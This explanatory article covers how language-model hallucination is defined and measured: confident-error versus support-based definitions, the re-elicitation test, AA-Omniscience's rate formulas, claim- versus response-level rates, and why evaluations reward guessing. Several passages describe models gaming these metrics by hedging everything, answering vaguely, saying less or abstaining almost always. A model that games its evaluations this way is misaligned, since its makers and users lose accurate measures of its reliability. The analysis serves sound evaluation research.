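# When language models hallucinate less, and how to measure hallucination rates

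## What counts as a hallucination?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their hallucinations range from a wrong date to a citation of an academic paper that does not exist. The false sentences are hard to spot because they usually read as fluently as the true ones around them. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer after the airline's support chatbot described a bereavement discount rule that the airline did not have.

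How often a language model hallucinates depends on the model, the question and the material the model has to work from. The measured rate also depends on the definition of hallucination, so two published rates may not measure the same thing. Researchers in machine translation used the word for output that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Others later applied it to summaries that were not faithful to the article, and many now apply it to almost any factual mistake by a chatbot.

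### How a language model produces an answer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. The model adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. No step checks whether the sentence is true. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes false output as a natural result of this design, because text that follows the statistical pattern of the training data is often accurate, but not always.

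A model's context is everything it has in front of it when it answers, including the question, the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions, and any documents or images. Engineers measure context in tokens. Many current models also work through a problem at some length before answering, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much they do this.

A model answers a closed-book question using only what it learned in training. In a grounded task, such as summarizing a report, it must base its answer on documents it is given. In both cases the model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying it does not know. How readily it abstains depends partly on whether its training rewarded guessing.

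### Errors against the world and errors against a document

Suppose a user asks, without supplying any sources, who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers Haruki Murakami. Jon Fosse won, so the answer conflicts with the world, which makes it a factuality error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) pairs this example with one in which the model summarizes a supplied news article. The article reports that a company called TechCorp had revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the model writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations. This is a faithfulness error because the summary conflicts with the supplied document, and a reader can catch it without knowing anything else about TechCorp. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) bases its classification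 on this distinction between factuality and faithfulness.

A statement can be factual but not faithful, meaning that it is true but the source doesn't support it. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article about asylum seekers that mentions only a "Mr Juncker". A model's summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The title and first name were correct, but neither was in the article. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by BART, an early summarising model. The source didn't support 862 of these items, of which 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm.

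An earlier study, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), found a much worse ratio, with more than 90% of the added material in the summaries it examined being wrong. The two figures do not show a trend, because Maynez and colleagues marked stretches of text while Cao and colleagues marked single items, and they tested different models. Neither figure describes the models of 2026. But the two figures do show that the share of unsupported statements is a poor guide to the share of false ones.

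Many papers also distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict a source, from *extrinsic* hallucinations, which add something the source neither supports nor refutes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates both with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine would contain an intrinsic hallucination, while one adding that China had begun testing a COVID-19 vaccine would contain an extrinsic one.

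The meaning of "extrinsic" has since shifted. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, uses the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date, since Paris held the Games in 2024, but it matches what the model learned. Conversely, if a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where they took place *according to the document*, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true.

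This distinction helps a developer decide whether to repair the model or give it newer information. People outside the company have trouble applying it because they usually cannot inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore draw their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. The distinction matters less to a user who asks about the latest Olympics, because the answer is wrong either way.

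### Hallucination as confident error

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means that the response contains no explicit expression of uncertainty. "I don't know" and "I am not sure, but maybe Murakami" therefore count as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination. Kim and colleagues argue that fluency no longer distinguishes one response from another, since nearly all model output is fluent, and that an error stated without hedging is more dangerous because it gives the reader no cue to check.

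Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reach the same definition by asking what a model should do when it is unsure. For example, a model might assign 60% confidence to a set of answers, of which 60% are correct. If every error counts as a hallucination, the model can avoid hallucinating only by withholding the whole set, including the correct answers. If it may say "probably", it can give all of them, and the reader knows which ones to check. Yona and colleagues call a wrong answer with such a warning a hypothesis.

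If only confident errors count as hallucinations, a model could bring its hallucination rate to zero by hedging every sentence. Yona and colleagues accept that uniform hedging gives the reader no information. They ask for hedges that match the model's own consistency, so that it says "I am uncertain" when its answer would probably change if the user asked again. Even so, a low rate of confident errors means little unless the tester also reports how often the model hedged or abstained.

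Most researchers agree that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty but do not apply this distinction in their own work. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 32 (35%) defined hallucination as a confident error, 36 as any factual error, 19 as output unfaithful to a source, and 4 as inconsistency within a response. The team also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one agreed with the distinction, but only 4 said their own work had made it.

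The survey is small and its respondents were volunteers. The audit's categories are also coarse. For example, it puts *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although the paper argues at length against that definition. The broad result still holds, because moving a few papers to other categories would not give the field a majority definition.

### The re-elicitation test

Confident errors may have different causes. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to produce it this time. Kim and colleagues separate the two with a test that needs no access to the model's internals:

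1. Put the original question to the model and compare the answer with the known correct one. If it is correct, stop.
2. Write about ten rewordings that ask for the same fact and add no hint.
3. Put each rewording to the model, if possible under several instructions (such as "Output only the answer") and several decoding settings.
4. Label the question. If any answer is correct, the error is a *semantic illusion*. If none is correct and none expresses uncertainty, it is a *confabulation*. If none is correct but at least one expresses uncertainty, the label is *expressed uncertainty*, which does not count as a hallucination.

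Suppose a model answers the Nobel question with "Haruki Murakami". The tester then asks ten reworded versions, such as "Which writer received the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" and "The 2023 literature Nobel went to whom?" The model names Murakami or another wrong author nine times and Jon Fosse, the correct winner, once. The error is a semantic illusion because one rewording was enough to produce the right name. If all ten answers had been wrong and unhedged, it would be a confabulation, as one might expect from a model whose training data end before the prize announcement. If the model had given nine wrong names and one "I don't know", it would be expressed uncertainty.

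The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

Kim and colleagues used thirty rewordings, three or four instructions and five decoding settings in their own experiments. Using only ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as using all thirty, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two sets of labels match completely. The team also checked that the rewordings did not make the correct answer more probable by adding information.

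The confabulation label nonetheless depends on how many rewordings the tester tries. An eleventh rewording may produce the right answer and turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but further rewordings can never do the reverse. The measured share of confabulations is thus an upper bound on the share of errors where the model cannot access the knowledge. One of the models answered the median semantic illusion correctly on only 13% of the variants. If rewordings were independent, ten in a row would all miss at that rate with probability 0.87<sup>10</sup>, or about 25%, and thirty in a row with a probability below 2%. Real rewordings resemble one another, so these figures are only indicative.

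The test is also better suited to diagnosing errors than to measuring how often they occur, because it labels questions rather than the individual answers a user sees. Suppose the model answers "Murakami" without hedging to the original question, says "I don't know" to one later variant, and never answers correctly. The test labels the question "expressed uncertainty", even though a user who asked the original question would have received a confident falsehood. Conversely, if the model abstains on the original question and answers one rewording correctly, the formal definition makes the case a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination.

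"Confabulation" also has other meanings. NIST uses it for any confidently stated false content, and for output that diverges from the input or contradicts the model's earlier statements. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) reserves it for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Under the re-elicitation test, that error would count as a semantic illusion, which is nearly the opposite label, although the two papers share an author, Yarin Gal.

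### Which errors can existing methods correct?

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using closed-book questions from the public datasets TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When the instructions did not invite the model to admit ignorance, 62% of the questions it got wrong were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed.

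Correction worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that use outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations and a larger share of the semantic illusions. Detectors that rely on uncertainty gave their highest average hallucination scores to questions on which the model had expressed doubt, so a detector can look effective by flagging answers that already carry a warning.

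Part of the gap in correction may be built into the labels. A confabulation is by definition an error that dozens of attempts failed to fix, so one more attempt will probably fail too. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that use no rewording. That rules out leakage from the test into the methods, but the selection effect remains, because questions a model has never answered correctly are bound to be harder to repair than those it has answered correctly at least once. The result is still useful in practice, since ten rewordings take little compute and can indicate whether a low-compute fix is worth trying.

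We don't know how far the percentages apply to other models. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and a larger model that has learned more facts could make a quite different mix of errors.

### The rival view: any unsupported statement counts

Maynez and colleagues say a summary contains a hallucination if the source document doesn't support some part of it, even if that part is tentatively worded or true. They did not regard every such addition as a fault, and neither did Cao and colleagues, who thought a detail like Juncker's title could help the reader.

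Liu and colleagues generalise the idea beyond documents. A tester must first specify a reference (an article, a database, the real world), what the model can see of it, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference. The result can depend on which reference the tester chooses. For example, if a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address, the answer is false according to the passage, even though it is true in the real world.

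Liu and colleagues argue against the confidence view with the example of an agent, a model that acts on a web page, that fails to notice the page's "Submit" button. Under that view, if the agent says it is unsure how to proceed, it has avoided a hallucination, but the task still fails. This is a fair point about usefulness, though it hardly shows that the agent's honest reply should count as a hallucination. Their own definition also depends partly on tone, since it excludes "X is likely true" unless the model gives a figure such as 70%.

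The three most common definitions in the audit give different verdicts on the same statements:

| Statement by the model | Confident error | Any factual error | Unsupported by the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Murakami won", with no sources supplied | Yes | Yes | No document to check |
| "Maybe Murakami, but I am not sure", with no sources supplied | No | Yes | No document to check |
| "TechCorp exceeded expectations", from an article that reports a shortfall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
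| "Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", from an article that has only "Mr Juncker" | No | No | Yes |

For closed-book questions, the confident-error definition is more informative because it separates errors stated confidently, which mislead readers, from hedged ones, which prompt readers to check. It also gives a model credit for abstaining. For grounded tasks, the standard of support works better. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's record needs to know that every line comes from the record. Under this standard, an invented allergy counts as a hallucination even if the summary says "possibly", and so does a guess about the patient's history that happens to be correct. Support is also easier to check than factuality, because a checker needs only the document and the summary, rather than a trustworthy account of the world.

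## How is a hallucination rate calculated?

Once a tester has decided which answers are hallucinations, the rate still depends on what the tester divides them by. Suppose a model faces a set of closed-book questions. Let C be the number it answers correctly, W the number it answers wrongly, and A the number on which it abstains or gives only part of the answer. The same three counts yield at least three different "hallucination rates":

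| Fraction | Name used below | What it tells a user |
|---|---|---|
| W/(C+W+A) | Overall error rate | How often a question leads to a wrong answer |
| W/(C+W) | Error rate when answering | How often an answer is wrong, given that the model offers one |
| W/(W+A) | Error rate on missed questions | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

If a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30, the same results give an error rate of 10% on all questions, 14% on the questions it answered, and 25% on the questions it either got wrong or abstained on.

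Even specialist writers confuse the denominators. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines a hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those two figures can't share a denominator, because they add up to 142%. The 88% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. Those made up 46% of the total, so the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly, which is poor but less than half the rate the article's definition implies.

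### How AA-Omniscience works

The 88% comes from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Version 1.1, announced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

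An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original questions. It took facts from official documentation and other authoritative publications and turned each into a question with one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. It then revised or discarded the faulty ones. For example, it narrowed the ambiguous question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that date is not a fact about Python itself. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard.

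For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. These changes alone lower most models' scores, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Because the test leaves out easy questions, its scores also don't measure how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use, where many questions are much easier.

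The test itself runs as follows:

1. The model receives each question once, with no documents, search or other tools.
2. In the original version, the instructions ask for the answer alone and tell the model to say so if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer.
3. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna in version 1.1, compares the response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.
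4. Artificial Analysis computes accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate from the four totals.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, for which the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partial, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the question counts as not attempted.

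The grading instructions also cover hedged guesses. In one example, a model is asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and it replies that it does not know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader should mark this as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. AA-Omniscience therefore comes close to the confident-error definition of Kim and colleagues. But the grader should mark "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library. A programmer might well accept "1.5", so W includes some responses that are imprecise rather than invented.

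The net score is 100 × (C − W)/(C + W + A), where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers, and A the number of abstentions and partial answers. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an abstention or partial answer scores zero, so the net score ranges from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis publishes W/(W + A) as the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

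Models are asked each question only once, and although their answers can change between runs, their scores change little. Jackson and colleagues ran the original test ten times on a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005 in each model's score. That is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, so 0.005 would be half a point on the published scale. Version 1.1 has half as many questions, so its scores should vary somewhat more, but not enough to affect large differences between models.

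Two other limits matter more. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. The authors also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favor models from the same family.

### Two models, three rates

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the overall error rate, so the model answered 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions incorrectly. It abstained or answered partially on the remaining 9%. Its error rate on missed questions, the 21% it didn't answer correctly, is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. Since Artificial Analysis rounds the two published figures to whole numbers, the exact rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

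Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on the same questions. Its overall error rate also depends on its accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives an accuracy of 50% on the older version. If its accuracy on version 1.1 is about 48%, Argon misses 52% of the questions and answers 4% of those wrongly, so it answers about 2% of all questions wrongly. Whatever Argon's accuracy, its overall error rate is at most about 4%, because it can't exceed the error rate on missed questions.

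| | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Gemini 4 Argon (high), assuming 48% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of 3,000 | about 2,370 | about 1,440 |
| Wrong | about 360 | about 60 |
| Abstained or partial | about 270 | about 1,500 |
| Overall error rate | 12% | 2% |
| Error rate when answering | 13% | 4% |
| Error rate on missed questions | 57% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 is wrong on about one in eight of these questions, which were chosen to be hard, though the last row alone might mislead a reader into thinking it is wrong more often than right. Argon makes far fewer errors by every measure, but it doesn't give a full answer about half the time.

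The choice between Fable 5.2 and Argon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12*k* and Argon scores 48 − 2*k*, so they tie when *k* is about 3. For someone settling a pub quiz dispute, the right penalty is probably lower than that, which makes Fable 5.2 the better choice. For a pharmacist checking a dose, it could be far higher, which would make Argon better.

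The Fable 5.2 result describes a product that contains more than one model. It comes from a setup with a "default fallback", which sends questions that trigger Anthropic's safety filters to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, the fallback model handled about 8% of the tasks in its wider set of tests, mostly scientific questions.

### A model can learn more and have a higher rate

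The error rate on missed questions has a different denominator for each model. Fable 5.2's is about 630 questions, and Argon's is more than twice that. As a model learns more, its denominator shrinks, so its rate can rise even if it makes no new mistakes.

If a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40, its error rate on missed questions is 10/50, or 20%. Its developer then trains a new version that correctly answers 30 of the questions the old one abstained on, so it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. The error rate on missed questions rises to 10/20, or 50%, although the user receives the same wrong answers as before and 30 more correct ones.

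Real upgrades usually combine this effect with a greater readiness to guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy on the older question set rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of missed questions gives the overall error rate, which rose by less than two points, from 22.0% to 23.8%. The gain in accuracy canceled out this increase in the net score. Similarly, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

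The net score can hide differences in how often models are wrong, just as the hallucination rate can exaggerate them. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis gave Argon a score of 42 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 43. But Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, while Astra had 63% and 51%, so Argon answered about 7.5% of all questions incorrectly and Astra about 19%.

### How a weak model can score well

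A model can also get a low hallucination rate by knowing little and declining to answer nearly every question. For example, a model might answer three questions out of 100, two of them correctly, and abstain on the other 97. It missed 98 questions but answered only one of them wrongly, so its error rate on missed questions is 1/98, or about 1%. That would be lower than any leading model's rate, even though a third of the answers it gives are wrong and it is almost useless as a source of facts.

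Something like this happens on the actual leaderboard. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 8%. On the older version, Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B in first place, with a rate of 1%. Small models can store fewer facts, and Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises clearly with size while the hallucination rate does not reliably fall. These two models therefore probably have low rates more because they abstain than because they know the answers.

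In the first results, from November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a hallucination rate of 26%, against 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) presented Haiku as the leader on this measure. But Haiku's accuracy was only 16%, and it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, so it was wrong more often than it was right. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions. If we leave out abstentions and partial answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong and 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku made fewer than half as many errors because it answered less often, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

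The net score does not fully solve the problem, because a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original study. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point for a wrong answer, so that a model answering everything with 50% accuracy would score 25 instead of 0. No model came close to abstaining on every question, and the highest abstention rate was 58%. Artificial Analysis has since used a different approach in its Intelligence Index, an average over many tests, by giving accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

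A tester can avoid most of these problems by publishing C, W and A, with partial answers as a separate count. Partial answers are few but not negligible. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on the older version, but its correct and wrong answers cover only 91.0% of the questions, so about 2.4% received partial answers. Artificial Analysis counts these with the abstentions, although a user who receives "25" instead of "24.8" has received an answer.

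### From false claims to false responses

All the rates so far are defined for responses that contain a single claim. This suits questions like "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?", but a biography or a medical summary may contain dozens of claims. A tester can then report either a claim-level rate (the share of claims that are hallucinated) or a response-level rate (the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination).

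The response-level rate is usually much higher than the claim-level rate. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false and errors are independent, a response with *n* claims is free of error with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the response-level rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1% of claims are false and each response has eight claims, the response-level rate is 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or about 7.7%. With 50 claims per response, it is about 39%. To reduce the response-level rate for eight claims to 1%, a developer would have to cut the claim-level rate to about 0.13%.

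But errors in real text are rarely independent. If a model confuses two scientists with the same name, it may give the wrong birthplace, employer and prize in the same paragraph. A model also bases each new sentence on the ones it has already written, so one false statement can lead to others that agree with it. Errors also cluster on obscure topics, since a model that lacks one fact about a minor village probably lacks the next one too.

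Clustering lowers the response-level rate for a given claim-level rate. Consider 1,000 responses with eight claims each, so that a 1% claim-level rate means 80 false claims:

| How the 80 false claims fall | Responses with an error | Response-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same response | 80 | 8% |
| Independently | about 77 | 7.7% |
| Four in each affected response | 20 | 2% |
| All eight claims in each affected response | 10 | 1% |

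More generally, the response-level rate equals *np* divided by the average number of false claims in the responses that have any. A claim-level rate of 1% can therefore mean a response-level rate anywhere from 1% to 8%. A tester who doesn't know how the errors cluster can't convert one rate into the other, and has to count the affected responses directly.

When responses differ in length, the hallucination rate can also depend on how it is averaged. Suppose one response makes a single claim, which is false, and another makes 99 claims, all true. Pooling the claims gives a rate of 1%, while averaging the two responses' rates gives 50%. Pooling suits a developer who wants to know how reliable a typical claim is, and averaging by response suits one who wants each user's response to count equally. Anyone who publishes a claim-level rate should state which method they used.

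For many professional uses, the response-level rate is the one that matters. A court will not excuse an invented precedent because the other 30 citations are real. Artificial Analysis applies this standard in its version of a legal test from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Models produce legal documents for 120 private tasks, and three judge models check the work. A document that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination. The judges have to decide what counts as material, but limiting the rule this way keeps a trivial error from counting as much as an invented case.

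### Why a low claim-level rate is not enough

A model can lower its claim-level rate by saying less. For example, one model might describe Marie Curie's career in 20 claims, one of which is false, for a rate of 5%. Another might say only that she was a famous scientist who studied radioactivity and won a Nobel Prize. All three claims are true, so its rate is 0%, but it leaves out her second Nobel Prize and nearly everything else a reader might want to know.

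A model can also lower its claim-level rate by being vague, without shortening its answer. "Curie was born in the nineteenth century" is much less likely to be wrong than "Curie was born on 7 November 1867", and "several studies have found a benefit" is less likely to be wrong than a named study with a sample size. A checker counts each vague statement as a true claim, so a developer who trained a model only to minimize this rate could end up with long, fluent answers that contain hardly any information.

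Testers can expose this by reporting recall, the share of the relevant facts that a response includes. If a reference list has 25 facts about Curie and the two responses cover 19 and 3 of them, their recall is 76% and 12%. Most open questions, however, have no complete list of facts that a good answer should contain. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead choose a number of supported facts, *K*, that a reader would want. A response with *K* or more supported facts gets full recall, and one with fewer gets a proportional share. The choice of *K* is somewhat arbitrary, and a model can still pad its answer with easy facts. At a minimum, a tester should report the average number of claims per response next to the claim-level rate, so that readers can see whether a model became more accurate or only made fewer claims.

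### Why models rank differently on other tests

SimpleQA Verified is a closed-book test of 1,000 short factual questions that Google researchers published in 2025. They built it by cleaning up SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test with some incorrect reference answers and many near-duplicate questions. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. In the notation above, it equals 2C/(2C + 2W + A). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 at publication, 55.6%.

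The choice of formula alone can change the ranking. If we apply F1 to the older AA-Omniscience results, GPT-6 Astra gets about 69% and Gemini 4 Argon about 63%. But Argon has a clearly lower hallucination rate, and their net scores are a point apart. F1 favors Astra because an extra correct answer raises it a good deal, while answering wrongly instead of abstaining lowers it relatively little.

The FACTS Benchmark Suite, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2025, covers a wider range of tasks in four parts:

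- *Parametric* asks closed-book factual questions.
- *Search* asks questions that the model must answer with the help of a web search tool.
- *Multimodal* asks questions about images, and checks whether the answer covers the essential facts without contradicting them.
- *Grounding* asks for long answers based on a supplied document. A response fails if any part of it lacks support in the document, or if it is too evasive to meet the user's request.

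Gemini 3 Pro had the best average at launch, 68.8%. That result, like the one for SimpleQA Verified, predates Fable 5.2 and Argon, so neither shows which model is best in December 2026. The average also combines skills that a model may not have in equal measure, such as remembering facts, summarizing a document faithfully and reading a chart. The Grounding part scores each response as a whole and penalizes evasion, so the strategy that gives a tiny model a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience would fail there.

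Rankings can differ by subject even within one test. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from the health scores than from the overall ranking, and more still from a test on the kinds of questions its staff ask.

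## Why do models guess, and what happens when they may decline to answer?

Much of the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience comes from how readily each model declines to answer. A model that lacks a fact can say so, but many models give a wrong answer instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which leads it to make false statements even if the text contains none. Later training should remove them, but developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument and adds an experiment on four leading models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

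### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Language models rarely misspell words, but they often get obscure birthdays wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, but a person's name gives no clue to their birthday. OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), illustrates this with pet photos. Given enough labeled photos, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photos will teach it to work out a pet's birthday.

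Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a bound by showing that producing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text. The argument runs as follows:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Assume that the training text contains no errors.
2. Set up a classification test. Half of its examples come from the training text, so they are valid, and half are errors picked at random from E.
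3. Use the language model as the classifier. Label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise.
4. Consider the errors that this classifier labels valid. Each makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much.
5. Consider the valid texts that it labels invalid. If they make up 10% of the training text, they make up 5% of the test. A calibrated model also draws about 10% of its own output from below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it is therefore false, and the model's error rate is again about twice the classifier's.

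Adding the two cases gives the bound:

error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The short form, "at least twice the misclassification rate", leaves out the last two terms. When the model answers questions, |V|/|E| is the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is only about 0.5%. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer, which makes the term so large that the bound rules out no error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions on which the model can't abstain.

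The other term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does. A weather forecaster passes a similar check if the average forecast is a 30% chance of rain and it rains on 30% of days, even if the individual forecasts are poor. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it adjusts the model to better predict the training text. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions.

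Suppose the classifier gets 10% of a birthday test wrong and δ is 2%. The model's error rate is then at least 20% − 0.5% − 2% = 17.5%.

### Facts that appear only once

A developer can't list the facts missing from the training text, but can estimate how common they are by counting the facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues divide this count by the number of training examples to get what they call the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for a simpler setting without questions or abstentions.

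Imagine that the training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the last three give the birthdays of three private people, one each, so the singleton rate is 3/10. By an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, there is about a 30% chance that the next birthday statement would be about someone who isn't in the text. A calibrated model produces statements about such people roughly as often as real text does. It has to invent their birthdays and gets 364 out of 365 wrong, so about 30% of its birthday statements are false.

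The three private people only indicate how many other people are missing. The model doesn't have to get those three wrong, because a good enough learner could memorize their birthdays.

The theorem itself needs far more than ten statements, because it subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for a training set of *N* examples. If 20% of the facts are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. National capitals appear repeatedly in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate for them, and models do in fact rarely get them wrong.

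### Why guessing survives later training

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its score. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with some hallucinations, so declining to answer may still score worse than making something up.

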